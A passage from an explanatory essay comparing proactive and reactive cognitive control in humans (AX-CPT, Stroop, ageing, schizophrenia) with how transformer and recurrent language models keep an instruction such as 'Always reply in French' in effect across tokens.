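On this account, BX trials are hard partly because AX trials are seven times as common in the original version of the task. When the probe is clearly an X, the odds before considering the cue are therefore 7 to 1 in favour of the target response. The evidence about the cue has to be more than seven times as likely under B as under A before the non-target response is more likely to be correct. A person who has kept a strong trace of the cue has this evidence when the X appears, but one who hasn't must retrieve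 it from memory while the X is already biasing her towards the wrong response.

In these terms, the modes depend on how quickly a person encodes the cue, how fast the memory of it decays during the delay, and how quickly she can retrieve it at the probe. Strong encoding and slow decay give something like proactive control, while fast decay followed by retrieval gives something like reactive control. This description doesn't require two separate mechanisms. Shvartsman and colleagues also argue that decay can protect against noisy encoding, since holding on to a misread cue at full strength would do more harm than letting it fade.

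The model reproduces the general pattern of results in several tasks with one set of parameters. This is a reason to take it seriously, but matching general patterns is a much weaker test than predicting individual answers.

### How reliable is one person's score?

Healthy adults make so few errors in the AX-CPT that a single one can change a person's score a great deal. Someone who does 20 AY and 20 BX trials without an error has an error index of 0. One error on an AY trial would raise it to (1.5 − 0.5)/(1.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, nearly as high as the index of the invented proactive participant, who made five AY errors.

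Cooper, Gonthier and colleagues (2017) examined the problem in *The Role of Psychometrics in Individual Differences Research in Cognition* using Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the trials in a test rank the people who take it. A common minimum is 0.70. In the student sample from Gonthier and colleagues' no-go experiment, alpha for accuracy in the ordinary version was 0.39 on AY trials and 0.31 on BX trials, with only ten trials of each type per student. Adding no-go trials produced many more BX errors, but alpha rose only to 0.39 on BX trials and fell to 0.15 on AY trials.

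Using more trials improves reliability. In an online sample, Cooper and colleagues compared people's accuracy in two sessions a few days apart. The agreement between sessions on AY trials was 0.26 with six trials per session, 0.69 with twelve and 0.70 with eighteen. On BX trials it was 0.42, 0.60 and 0.63. Reliability was also generally higher in people with schizophrenia, whose accuracy varied more.

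Noise in individual scores does not make the group results unreliable, because averaging over 92 people removes much of it. An experiment can therefore provide convincing evidence that no-go trials change the average, but little information about any one student. Individual scores still have some value. In two student samples, people with greater working memory capacity did better on BX trials, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.38.

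Snijder and colleagues had 128 people complete 30 online sessions over six weeks. The four tasks were the AX-CPT, the Stroop task, a task-switching test and a test of memory for word lists. Each task had baseline, proactive and reactive versions, and participants did every version twice, three weeks apart.

| Baseline AX-CPT score | Agreement within a session | Agreement after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
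| Proactive index, errors | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Proactive index, times | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| d′-context | 0.78 | 0.39 |

The scores are fairly consistent within a day but poorly predict the same person's scores three weeks later. This may be partly because people really changed. Everyone received the strategy training between the two baseline sessions, and some may have kept using the strategy.

The way researchers calculate a score also matters. Snijder and colleagues reanalysed response times with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which uses every trial to separate differences between people from the variation in each person's own responses. Across the four tasks, the average correlation between the two occasions rose from 0.39 to 0.85. (This analysis covered the slowing caused by interference, such as the slowing on BX trials, and not the proactive index.)

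### Weak agreement across tasks

If some people are generally better at control than others, those who show little interference in one task should show little in the others. Snijder and colleagues found almost no sign of this. Correlations between tasks averaged about zero, and 33 of the 36 they calculated from the first round of testing were between −0.20 and 0.20. The improved analysis did not change this result, so unreliable scores probably don't explain it.

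Yet the same battery worked well for groups. Tang and colleagues made 26 main predictions about how the proactive and reactive versions would change average performance, and 20 held. The two findings are compatible because a change in the task can push most people towards preparing even if the people who respond most strongly to it in the Stroop task differ from those who do so in the AX-CPT.

This makes it risky to call someone "a proactive person" based on one task. People could still have a general preference for one mode, though, because the correlations between tasks were based on the size of interference effects, and a person can keep interference small either by preparing or by recovering quickly.

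### What a score can show about mechanism

A positive index is good evidence that the cue changed how a person dealt with the probe, but weaker evidence that the change happened before the probe arrived. A system could do nothing during the delay and look up the cue only when the probe appears. If it found an A, it would lean towards the target response because A usually goes with it. This system would make AY errors and few BX errors, just like a person who prepared. Bayes' rule gives the same final odds whether the cue is taken into account before or after the probe, so errors alone can't show which happened. The same problem arises when researchers give the AX-CPT to a language model.

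Response times help distinguish proactive from reactive control, since people should take longer to recall the cue after the probe than to give an answer they have already prepared. A system with very fast retrieval, however, might show no delay. Some researchers have also shown people irrelevant letters between the cue and the probe, which should hurt the performance of those who are holding the cue in mind. But Gonthier and colleagues point out that if performance changes, it is unclear whether people stopped using proactive control or kept trying to use it and did so less well.

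The most direct evidence comes from measuring brain activity during the delay between cue and probe. In earlier imaging studies that Gonthier and colleagues cite, strategy training increased sustained activity in lateral prefrontal cortex during this delay, and no-go trials with a money penalty reduced it. Those studies were small, with 16 people in the no-go experiment, but they provide evidence about the timing of control that counts of AY and BX errors cannot.

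## What ageing and frontal damage do to the balance

Healthy older adults tend to make fewer errors than young adults on AY trials of the AX-CPT, in which the cue predicts an X but another letter appears. Preparing for the X causes errors on these trials, so older adults may do better because they prepare less. A general weakening of cognitive control would be unlikely to reduce their errors.

In *Context processing in older adults* (2001), Braver, Barch and colleagues tested a model that predicted ageing would make people worse at a simple control task in some respects and better in others. They gave several versions of the task to 81 older and 175 young adults, and the results closely matched the predictions. The older group's gains are stronger evidence for the model than its losses, since almost any theory of ageing predicts that older people will do worse. Braver's laboratory also reports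 that older adults have more difficulty using cues at more advanced ages and when they have Alzheimer's disease.

### Slow but correct answers

Older adults do worse on BX trials, but Braver cites a 2005 study of healthy ageing and early Alzheimer's disease in which the deficit was mainly in speed and much less in accuracy. He takes this as a sign that older adults' reactive control may be relatively intact.

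Someone who hasn't prepared for a BX trial and can't recall the cue will usually press the wrong button. A slow, correct answer therefore suggests the person recovered the goal after the X appeared. Caution could also make people slow and accurate, but it should slow them on the other trials too.

Lieder and Iwama's formulas for AY and BX errors illustrate the same point numerically. The table uses invented values for *p*, the chance that a person prepares, and *r*, the chance that she recalls the rule at the probe.

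| | *p* | *r* | AY errors | BX errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares often, recalls well | 0.8 | 0.9 | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Prepares less, recalls well | 0.4 | 0.9 | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Prepares less, recalls poorly | 0.4 | 0.6 | 14.0% | 21.0% |

Preparing less halves AY errors and raises BX errors, though BX errors remain uncommon. If recall also gets worse, both become frequent. The results from older adults resemble the second row much more than the third.

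### Older adults in the Stroop task

The AX-CPT cannot measure the two modes separately, so Ball et al. used a Stroop task with animal drawings. The list-wide version of this task encourages proactive control, and the item-specific version encourages reactive control.

Ball et al. tested 60 older adults with an average age of 74. The table shows how much clashes slowed them, alongside the earlier results from young adults.

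| Version | Young adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| List-wide, clashes rare | 115 ms | 173 ms |
| List-wide, clashes common | 86 ms | 156 ms |
| Item-specific, drawings that seldom clashed | 88 ms | 120 ms |
| Item-specific, drawings that usually clashed | 64 ms | 89 ms |

In the item-specific version, older adults reduced interference by 31 milliseconds, at least as much as young adults, who reduced it by 24. In the list-wide version, older adults reduced it by 17 milliseconds, compared with 29 for young adults. The older adults' list-wide reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), and Ball et al. concluded that they were not using proactive control.

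This experiment alone does not justify that conclusion. The reported test implies that the data are consistent with any reduction from about zero to 35 milliseconds, including the young adults' 29. Ball et al. also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are if there is a difference with how probable they are if there is none. It was 0.59, which favours "no difference" by less than two to one, and they acknowledge that this is weak evidence.

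Their second experiment is more convincing. It tested another 81 older adults on three kinds of Stroop task, which included some neutral items, such as the word "table" printed on a drawing of an animal. Someone who ignores the words throughout a list should name neutral items faster, because the word distracts her less. The older adults were only 3 to 7 milliseconds faster when clashes were common, and the Bayes factor favoured "no difference" by about eight to one.

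In another part of the experiment, participants also had to press a button whenever they saw a particular word, such as "lamp". Young adults in an earlier study had missed this word more often in lists where most items clashed, presumably because they were ignoring the words. Older adults noticed it about equally often in both kinds of list (86 and 85 percent of the time in the version with animals). They seem not to have prepared, and so avoided a drawback of preparation, as they did on AY trials.

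Some earlier studies found that older adults benefit as much as young adults from a list with many clashes. Ball et al. point out that each item in those lists usually clashed, so people could have responded to the items without preparing for the list. Their own older participants showed a large benefit of this kind, with interference falling from 140 to 90 milliseconds on the drawings that clashed more often in some lists than in others.

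Ball et al. had no young participants of their own. Ileri-Tayar, Bugg and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Control Declines While Reactive Control Is Preserved Across the Adult Lifespan*, tested 327 young, middle-aged and older adults on a colour-word Stroop task with spoken answers. Signs of proactive control were clear in the young group, weaker in the middle-aged group and absent in the older group, while the measures of reactive control did not change with age. How often the word and colour clashed made no difference when people read the words aloud, as we would expect if it matters only when a goal has to compete with a habit. This is the best evidence so far that proactive control declines with age and reactive control does not, and it also suggests that the decline begins well before old age.

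### Brain activity at the cue and the probe

Brain imaging gives more direct evidence about timing. According to Braver, studies have found that older adults have less lateral prefrontal activity than young adults when the cue appears, but more when the probe appears, especially on BX trials.

Both changes occurred in the same regions. Brain scanners measure blood oxygen, and ageing affects blood vessels, but if older brains merely gave a weaker signal, activity in those regions should be lower at both the cue and the probe. The extra activity at the probe is harder to interpret. It may come from recalling the cue, but older adults also take longer to answer BX trials, and longer processing can increase the measured signal whatever the person is doing.

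Older adults' prefrontal cortex can be active even though it responds less at the cue. In *Age related changes in neural mechanisms of prospective memory*, 41 older and 47 younger adults had to remember to respond to certain events while doing another task. Having this intention raised sustained activity in the front of the prefrontal cortex less in the older group, because their activity was already higher in blocks with nothing to remember. So older adults' brains may be highly active throughout a task, with little of that activity specific to the goal.

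### Schizophrenia and strategy training

People with schizophrenia, an illness that affects perception, thought and motivation, show a similar pattern in the AX-CPT. They do poorly on BX trials but have relatively little difficulty with AY trials. Researchers have also compared them with healthy people in the Stroop task.

*Proactive and reactive cognitive control and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex dysfunction* reports such a comparison in people having their first episode of the illness. In the AX-CPT, the increase in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (the upper part of the lateral prefrontal cortex) activity from A cues to B cues was smaller in patients than in healthy people (p = 0.016). In the Stroop task, the increase in the same region from congruent to incongruent words did not differ reliably between the groups (p = 0.64).

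The group difference also varied between tasks when this was tested directly. This is evidence for a specific problem with preparation, although the two tasks differ in other ways too. The AX-CPT requires people to remember a letter, while a Stroop word and its colour are both on the screen when the person answers.

If patients and older adults rely on reactive control because they make little use of the cue, teaching them to use it should change both their answers and the timing of their brain activity. Edwards, Barch and Braver (2010), in *Improving Prefrontal Cortex Function in Schizophrenia Through Focused Training of Cognitive Control*, taught patients why the cue matters and how to use it to prepare a response. Before training, the patients had less brain activity than healthy people at the cue and more at the probe. Afterwards, both their performance and the timing of their activity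 were closer to normal.

Training had much the same effect on older adults. According to Braver, their BX performance improved and their AY performance worsened. Activity in lateral prefrontal cortex rose at the cue and fell at the probe, and this change was statistically associated with the change in performance.

Practice, confidence or extra effort should have improved AY trials along with the rest, so the worse performance on them suggests that the older adults did start to prepare. They must therefore have been able to hold a cue in mind for at least a few seconds, even if they seldom did so before. It is less clear whether they would keep doing it in another task, and the title *Training and Transfer of Cue Updating in Older Adults Is Limited* suggests that they might not.

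### Patients with frontal damage

Ageing and schizophrenia both affect much of the brain, so neither isolates what the frontal lobes contribute. Patients with an injury confined to prefrontal cortex would provide a better test, but the direct evidence from them is limited. The groups Braver lists in his review include older adults, children, adolescents, people with schizophrenia, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder or depressed mood, and expert video-game players, but not patients with frontal lesions.

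Some evidence comes from the plain continuous performance test, a simpler relative of the AX-CPT. People watch a stream of letters and respond to every letter except X. *Theoretical Modeling of Cognitive Dysfunction in Schizophrenia by Means of Errors*, a review, links damage to the right frontal lobe with more missed responses, slower responses and a steeper decline in performance over the test. These patients evidently have trouble staying on task. But no letter in this test changes the meaning of a later one, so there are no AY or BX trials to compare, and a missed response could result from a lapsed goal, drowsiness or slow perception.

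*A Novel Perspective on the Proactive and Reactive Controls of Executive Function* describes giving the AX-CPT itself to people who had had a stroke some time before. Strokes can damage many parts of the brain besides the frontal lobes. The test also had only two blocks of 30 trials, of which 10 percent were AY and 10 percent BX, so each patient completed six trials of each of these two types. Given the low reliability that Cooper and colleagues found with so few trials, the test might reveal a large difference between groups but could show little about how an injury had changed one patient's control.

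Frontal damage also seems unlikely to produce the same pattern as ageing. In the dual-mechanisms framework, lateral prefrontal cortex is involved in both modes, so a large injury there should impair both preparation and recovery. Patients would then make many errors on both AY and BX trials, as in the third row of the earlier table. If they instead answered BX trials slowly but correctly, the framework would need an account of how they recovered the goal without the region that is supposed to reactivate it.

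### Other explanations

Older people are slower at almost everything, and this general slowing could explain their BX times without any change in control, but it cannot easily explain why they make fewer AY errors. In *Accounting for cognitive aging*, Rush, Barch and Braver also gave older and younger adults a simple test of processing speed, and still found age differences on the AX-CPT after allowing for speed.

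The Stroop results from Ball et al. point the same way. Clashes slowed their older adults about 1.4 times as much as young adults in the item-specific version. If slowing had multiplied every effect by 1.4, the list-wide reduction should have grown from 29 milliseconds to about 40. It was 17. (This compares separate experiments, so the exact figures deserve little weight.)

Another possibility is that older adults can prepare but choose not to. The training results fit this reading. So does an experiment by Braver, Paxton and colleagues (2009), *Flexible neural mechanisms of cognitive control within human prefrontal cortex*, in which money penalties shifted the timing of activity in some of young adults' prefrontal regions toward the pattern of untrained older adults. *Task context load induces reactive cognitive control* gave healthy young people more to keep in mind during the AX-CPT, to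 imitate the reduced memory capacity of older people and patients, and they became more reactive.

These experiments show that a healthy brain can produce the reactive pattern, but not that older adults produce it for the same reasons. Choice and decline may work together. In Lieder and Iwama's model, if the benefit of preparing exceeds the effort by one unit, the chance of preparing is 73 percent. If ageing makes a goal harder to hold and raises the effort by two units, the chance falls to 27 percent, although the person could still prepare if given a good enough reason.

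Older adults may also take in the cue poorly. Their lower brain activity when the cue appears is consistent with this, as is a finding in *Cognitive Control in Young and Older Adults*. With letter cues, older adults leaned toward reactive control and young adults toward proactive control. When the cues were male or female faces, the older adults' disadvantage in proactive control was smaller. The paper suggests that faces may have drawn more attention to the cue, or that having only two categories made the cues easier to process and remember.

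Encoding can't be so poor that the cue is lost, because people would then get BX trials wrong. But the cue could still leave a trace that is too weak to guide preparation and strong enough to recall later. Strategy training doesn't rule this out, since telling people that the cue is important may make them look at it more carefully. Varying the delay would help, because a trace that starts weak should impair performance even after a very short wait, while a goal that lapses should impair it more as the wait gets longer.

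### The signature of a reactive shift

General slowing and a lost cue each share some features with a shift toward reactive control, so no single score can identify that shift. The table shows the results each of the three should produce. The entries for a reactive shift match the results from older adults, and those in the other two columns are predictions.

| | Reactive shift | General slowing | Lost cue |
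|---|---|---|---|
| AY trials | Fewer errors | Slower responses | Fewer errors |
| BX trials | Slow but mostly correct | Slower, much like other trials | Many errors |
| Expecting interference throughout a list | Little or no benefit | Normal benefit, perhaps larger in milliseconds | Normal benefit, if the person remembers the task |
| An item that usually brings interference | Normal benefit | Normal benefit | Normal benefit |
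| Training to use the cue | BX better, AY worse | Little change | Helps only if the person now stores the cue |

People who shift towards reactive control keep their goals but fail to use them before they are needed. They can still act on a goal, more slowly, when something reminds them of it. Two kinds of help should therefore restore their performance. One is advance instruction to attend to the cue and prepare, which worked for older adults and for people with schizophrenia. The other is a clear trigger when the goal is needed, such as the drawings that usually clashed, which helped older adults reduce interference without any training. These people should have the most difficulty with goals that nothing in the situation brings to mind.

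## Does a language model keep any state between tokens?

Nothing in an English message serves as a reminder of "Always reply in French", so a language model that could only be reactive should have trouble following that instruction. There is a simple argument that a transformer can only be reactive:

1. Proactive control needs a goal that stays active from the cue until the moment of use.
2. After each token, a transformer keeps only the text and the cached keys and values.
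3. Cached keys and values do nothing until a later token reads them.
4. So the model recovers the goal at every token by matching a query against stored keys, which is reactive control.

The argument is correct about the mechanism, but less convincing about what holding a goal requires and whether recovering a goal at every token makes a system reactive.

### Does holding a goal require continuous firing?

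In Braver's framework, a person holds a goal through sustained activity in lateral prefrontal cortex. Recordings from monkeys have supported this idea since the 1970s. While a monkey remembers where a light flashed, some of its prefrontal neurons keep firing until it responds. A transformer has nothing like this, because it has no activity between tokens.

However, memories may not need continuous firing. *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex* describes a model by Mongillo and colleagues in which brief changes in the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons, store a memory without any rise in firing. A later input to the network reveals the memory, because the network's response depends on the altered synapses.

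*‘Activity-silent’ working memory in prefrontal cortex* (Stokes, 2015) reviews evidence for this kind of storage. In one experiment, monkeys had to remember a location and, for part of the delay, attend to a different one. While they attended to the other location, the firing specific to the remembered one almost disappeared, even on trials they got right. It came back when the other task ended. In another experiment, an irrelevant picture shown during the delay produced a prefrontal response that depended on what the monkey was remembering. Stokes compares this to sonar, in which a ping reveals the shape of something unseen.

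*Delay-Period Activity and Executive Functions of the Prefrontal Cortex* summarises an exchange about persistent firing. Constantinidis, Funahashi, Arnsten and their colleagues argued that this firing represents the remembered information and determines how well an animal remembers it. Earl Miller's group replied that firing on any one trial is sparse and comes in bursts, and that it looks persistent largely because it is averaged over many trials.

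Testing this requires recordings from many neurons at once on single trials. Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024), in *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, made such recordings in three monkeys that had to remember one of eight locations for about a second and a half. They trained a classifier to identify the remembered location from the firing. The information about location came and went, with "On" states averaging 192 milliseconds and "Off" states averaging 146. The remembered location explained 8.2 percent of the variation in firing rates during On states and 0.7 percent during Off states. Even in Off states, the location affected which pairs of neurons tended to fire in close succession, as we would expect if connections between neurons were holding the memory.

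In *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* (2025), Mozumder, Wang, Constantinidis and colleagues looked for coordinated silences in two other monkeys and found no more than would be expected by chance. They did find lapses in the information carried by the firing, and these were associated with errors. But when the parietal cortex had a lapse, prefrontal neurons lost only about 12 percent of their tuning to the remembered location, so a lapse in one region does not imply a lapse everywhere. They accept that synapses may help bridge the lapses, though less effectively than persistent firing.

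It would be unwise to define proactive control as requiring continuous firing. If Panichello and colleagues are right, the firing lapses several times per trial even when a monkey successfully remembers a location. The dispute is still open, though, and these monkeys were remembering a location for a few seconds, not following a rule for an hour.

A goal can be stored without being held. Stokes mentions studies of goal neglect in which people failed to use a rule that they could still repeat accurately at the end of the experiment. *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* proposes that a retrieval cue at the end of a delay can reactivate a silent trace. A person who reactivated a goal this way would be using reactive control by Braver's definition, since the goal would have been inactive until the cue.

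Silent storage is therefore compatible with both proactive and reactive control. They still differ in whether the goal affects anything before it is used. Whether neurons produce that effect by firing or through altered connections is a question about brains.

The key-value cache is much like silent working memory. Stokes writes that working memory is "expressed by the way the network responds to new input", and the same is true of the cache, which has no activity of its own but can affect the output at every new token. But the cache doesn't fade, whereas the synaptic mechanism he describes lasts only about two seconds in prefrontal cortex unless it is refreshed.

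### What a delay is for a model

In the AX-CPT, a person may wait four seconds between the cue and the probe, and their brain is active throughout. A language model computes nothing during a pause. If a customer leaves the travel assistant mid-conversation and returns a week later, the model computes the next token exactly as it would have after one second, unless someone has added the date to the text. The model therefore can't actively maintain a goal during the pause, and the passage of time alone can't make it lose one.

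For a model, the counterpart of a delay is the series of tokens between the instruction and its use. We can't conclude that a model is unable to hold a goal across those tokens just because its stored numbers do nothing until a later step reads them. The same is true of a computer simulation of a brain, which computes the state of its neurons at one instant, stores it, and uses it to compute the next. The stored numbers are idle between steps, but the simulated neurons could fire continuously throughout the simulation, so it would be odd to conclude that the simulated brain could not hold a goal.

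Suppose the customer pastes in an English hotel description of 400 tokens. At each of these tokens, attention can add information from "Always reply in French" to the token's hidden state. The next layer computes keys and values from that hidden state and stores them in the cache. When the assistant begins its reply, it can attend to the instruction's own tokens, or to tokens of the hotel description that now carry some of the instruction's information. The second route is called relay. In a model that uses relay, the goal has already affected some of the processing during the delay, so the model differs from the shopping list on the car seat.

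How much of an instruction a language model carries in state kept between tokens has to be measured. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) separates this from what the model carries in the generated text, which anyone could reread.

Unlike a transformer, the simulation replaces its whole state at every step, so it can pass information on indefinitely. In a transformer, attention at one layer reads the output of the layer below and passes its result to the layer above. Information moves up a layer each time it is passed on, so a model with 40 layers can pass it through a chain of at most 40 reads. Hidden states therefore can't pass a goal from each token to the next over thousands of tokens. An instruction can still reach distant tokens, because a single read can span the whole text.

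The model gets around this limit through the text it generates. Each token it produces goes in at the bottom layer, where the chain can start again. This happens in the assistant's French replies, where each French word becomes part of the text that affects the next one.

### Attention as retrieval and as gating

Reactive control often works by retrieving a goal from memory, so a language model may seem more reactive the more its attention resembles memory retrieval. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, argue that the resemblance is close. They compare keys to a book's index and values to its text. They propose that the hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe, stores something like keys, and that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, stores something like values.

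They also argue that people forget mainly because they fail to find a memory, not because they have lost it. In experiments by Shiffrin, people saw a series of word lists and tried to recall the list before the latest one. Recall depended on the length of that list and not on the length of the next, so the newer words had apparently not pushed out the older ones. Berens and colleagues had people remember where words had appeared. Over time, people recalled fewer locations, but those they recalled were no less precise.

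Instruction drift looks similar, since the instruction is intact in the cache but has less effect. The hippocampus is in the medial temporal lobe, which Braver links to reactive control. If attention works like the hippocampus, this link supports calling attention reactive but doesn't settle the question, since proactive control can also begin with retrieval.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares induction heads with human recall in more detail. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely to come next. If "light cat table" appeared earlier and the model has just reached "cat" again, an induction head makes "table" more likely. People do something similar when they recall a list of words in any order. After one word, they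 tend to recall another from nearby in the list, more often a later word than an earlier one.

Ji-An and colleagues fitted a standard model of human recall to the attention patterns of induction heads in 12 language models. The average error was between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with about 1.0 for a bell-shaped curve with the same number of parameters. They then disabled the 10% of heads that most resembled the recall model. In most of the language models they tested, this reduced the benefit from earlier text more than disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did. They caution that the heads may matter for some reason other than their resemblance to human memory.

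But human recall, on this account, doesn't consist only of looking things up. The recall model has a context vector that changes with every word:

$$t_i=\rho\,t_{i-1}+\beta\,t_i^{\mathrm{in}}$$

Here $t_{i-1}$ is the context before word $i$, $t_i^{\mathrm{in}}$ is what the word adds, $\beta$ sets how much of that enters the context, and $\rho$ keeps the context vector at length one. With $\beta=0.7$, a value that gives human-like recall, $\rho$ is about 0.71 if the words are unrelated. A word's weight in the context is then 0.70 when it appears, 0.50 one word later and 0.13 five words later. This context acts as the query, so what a person retrieves depends on a state carried from one word to the next.

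Induction heads don't need such a state because a transformer has a separate code for each position in the text. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that deeper models might build a running context in their hidden states, but they describe this as unexplored. The similar attention patterns are therefore poor evidence that a transformer carries anything forward.

Researchers have also compared attention with how the prefrontal cortex controls working memory. In models of this process, an input gate determines what enters memory and under what label, and an output gate determines what leaves it to guide a response. The dopamine signal in Braver's framework is an input gate. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) trained a tiny transformer, with two layers of two attention heads each, on a task that requires both kinds of gating.

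The task has two memory registers. At each step, the model receives the name of a register, a symbol, and an instruction to store the symbol in that register or ignore it. It must output whether the symbol matches the one already in the register. The model that Traylor and colleagues analysed got every test item right. Its second layer gave 86.8 percent of its attention to steps marked "store" and 0.4 percent to steps marked "ignore".

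To check that the keys were responsible, they took a step marked "store" and replaced only its keys with the ones it would have had if marked "ignore". Attention moved away from that step in every case. Replacing the query instead changed which register the model read. So the keys worked as input gates and the queries as output gates.

Whether a symbol would be easy to find was fixed when the model processed it, before any later question about it, which suggests that the cache is more than an inert record that the model reads when needed. The rest of the process does look like recovery on demand. All the old symbols stay in the transformer's cache, and the model has to find the latest one for the right register each time it answers. When a person updates a register, the new symbol presumably replaces the old one.

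Transformers don't always learn to work this way. Traylor and colleagues trained 20 more from different random starting points. Five scored perfectly and the rest scored between 94 and 99.99 percent, but many of the rest failed the replacement tests, so they had probably learned a different method. The researchers also call transformers "obviously bad models of human sequence processing", since they can access any earlier token and don't share the limits of human memory.

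### Rereading the instructions before every word

A trigger, such as conflict, sets off reactive control. Attention needs no trigger, because the model computes a query and compares it with every key at each token, whether the token is easy or hard. This is a problem for the argument's last step, which classifies recovering a goal at every token as reactive control.

Attention runs at every token, but what it retrieves can depend on a trigger, because the attention weights depend on the query. Training could produce queries that match an instruction well only when a related word or a conflict appears. The instruction would then have an effect only at those tokens.

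This could even happen while the model computes a single token. The early layers might favour an English word, and a later layer might then use the instruction to correct that. This would be late correction in Braver's sense, although it would finish before the model produced the token.

In the opposite case, the goal has a strong effect every time. An example would be a hotel receptionist who forgets her instructions within a second. The instruction to always reply in French is written on a sheet on her desk, and she rereads it before every word she hears or says. We can judge her by the checklist for the two modes.

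| Question | The receptionist | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| When is the goal active? | Before every word, with gaps between | Proactive control |
| What activates it? | A fixed routine, whatever the word | Proactive control |
| How does it deal with interference? | It is in force before she chooses a word | Proactive control |
| Which events does it affect? | All of them, including easy ones | Proactive control |
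| What does it cost? | One more reading for every word | Reactive control |
| When does it fail? | When someone takes the sheet away | Reactive control |

Between words, the goal is only on paper, like the shopping list on the car seat, so one could object that she never holds it. But the shopper agreed to the late meeting because she wasn't looking at her list when her colleague asked. If she had read it before every decision that day, she would have turned the meeting down.

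Gaps in a goal's activity matter only if something can happen during them. In Panichello and colleagues' monkeys, the signal to respond could come during a gap, and whether the neurons were in an On or an Off state when it came predicted how well and how quickly the monkey responded. Nothing can happen to the receptionist between readings, because she rereads the sheet before every word. Likewise, nothing can happen to a language model between tokens, because anything that happens to it arrives as a token.

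A better objection is that proactive control often means preparing for a particular event, and a rule can be in force without any such preparation. Suppose the receptionist does the AX-CPT with the cue written on her sheet. If she reads the cue during the blank and gets ready to press the target button, she is using proactive control. If she waits until the X appears and then checks the sheet to choose a button, she is using reactive control, however often she has read the cue before. Rereading makes the goal available at every step, but it doesn't guarantee that she uses it to prepare for a later one. Researchers can test separately whether language models prepare for words they have yet to produce.

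The argument shows that a transformer depends on stored information that it has to read repeatedly, but not that it can only be reactive. The architecture allows both kinds of control. If an instruction affects the processing of every token, this is closer to proactive control, at least for a standing instruction such as "Always reply in French". If the instruction has an effect only when something in the text brings it up, the control is reactive.

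### Recurrent and hybrid models

Not every language model keeps separate keys and values for every token. A recurrent model keeps a state of fixed size and updates it as each token comes in. Gershman and colleagues describe a simple case called linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. The model can then add each token to a single matrix $M$ and multiply the current query by it:

$$M_n=M_{n-1}+k_n^{T}v_n \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{output}=q_nM_n$$

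With the keys and values from the "French only Hello" example, the matrix after three tokens is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}20&0\\0&10\\20&20\\0&10\end{pmatrix}$$

The query for "Hello" was (2, 1, 0, 1), and multiplying it by $M$ gives (40, 20). Looking up each token separately gives the same result. The query's dot products with the three keys were 4, 2 and 0, and 4 × (10, 0) + 2 × (0, 10) + 0 × (10, 10) is also (40, 20). (Both versions leave out the division by 2.)

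In this kind of model, reading the instruction back and carrying it forward are two descriptions of the same calculation. This is another reason not to infer a model's mode of control from its looking things up. The equivalence is exact only without the softmax, although Gershman and colleagues cite ways to approximate softmax attention in a similar form.

The matrix has eight numbers after three tokens and would still have eight after three million, while a cache of the same keys and values has 18 numbers after three tokens and grows by six with each new one. But a small state makes it harder to keep an instruction separate from later text. The keys in this example have four numbers, so once there are more than four tokens, no set of queries can recover every token's value without interference from the others. If the model also shrank the old state by 1 percent at each token, less than 1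 percent of the instruction's original contribution would remain after 500 tokens.

A recurrent model therefore has to carry a standing instruction in its state until it is needed, and the instruction competes for space with everything that comes later. Holding a goal takes up limited capacity, as it does in people. If the state loses the instruction, no trigger can bring it back unless someone repeats it or the text still shows its effects. In this respect the model is worse off than older adults who rely on reactive control.

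Hybrid models combine attention layers with recurrent ones, so they could carry an instruction forward in the fixed-size recurrent state and also read it back from the cache. Their design doesn't determine how much they do of each. To test this, a researcher could give a hybrid model an instruction to reply in French, followed by some other text, then remove the instruction's keys and values from the cache and leave the recurrent state alone. If the model still answered English questions in French, it would have to be getting the goal from the recurrent state or from later tokens whose cached keys and values encoded it.

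## Is the instruction carried forward or read afresh?

Suppose the travel assistant is writing its fortieth reply under the system prompt "Always reply in French". The instruction can affect the next token in four ways. The model can attend to the instruction's own tokens (direct reading) or to later tokens that carry some of their content (relay). It can continue the pattern of the text, because 39 French replies make a fortieth likely. It can also draw on tendencies learned in training, such as generally doing what system prompts ask.

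A French reply could come from any of these, but an experimenter can test for each.

| Route | Where the information is | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | Keys and values of the instruction's tokens | Hide those tokens from the current token only, and see how much of the effect disappears |
| Relay | Keys and values of later tokens | Do the same with text that gives no hint of the instruction, and see how much of the effect remains |
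| Text | The words written so far | Replace the French replies with English ones and keep the instruction |
| Trained dispositions | The model's weights | Remove the instruction and see what the model does without it |

### Dilution

Attention weights sum to one, so every new token competes with the instruction. If a model attended equally to all tokens (uniform attention), a prompt of $P$ tokens would have this share of the attention after $i$ further tokens:

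$$\text{share}=\frac{P}{P+i}$$

A 200-token prompt would have 50 percent after 200 further tokens and about 1 percent after 20,000.

Trained models don't attend to all tokens equally. A token that scores 3 points above the rest gets about 20 times the attention weight of each other token. If every prompt token had that lead, the prompt would still get 17 percent of the attention after 20,000 tokens, and with a lead of 5 points it would get 60 percent. Dilution makes direct reading harder in a long conversation, but training could compensate for it.

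### Two prompts and one continuation

Xiang measured how long a prompt affects a model's hidden states. Xiang gave the model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written passage, and compared the hidden states at matching tokens. The weights and the passage are identical in both runs, so any difference must come from the prompts, either because later tokens attend to the prompt directly or because the tokens in between pass its information along.

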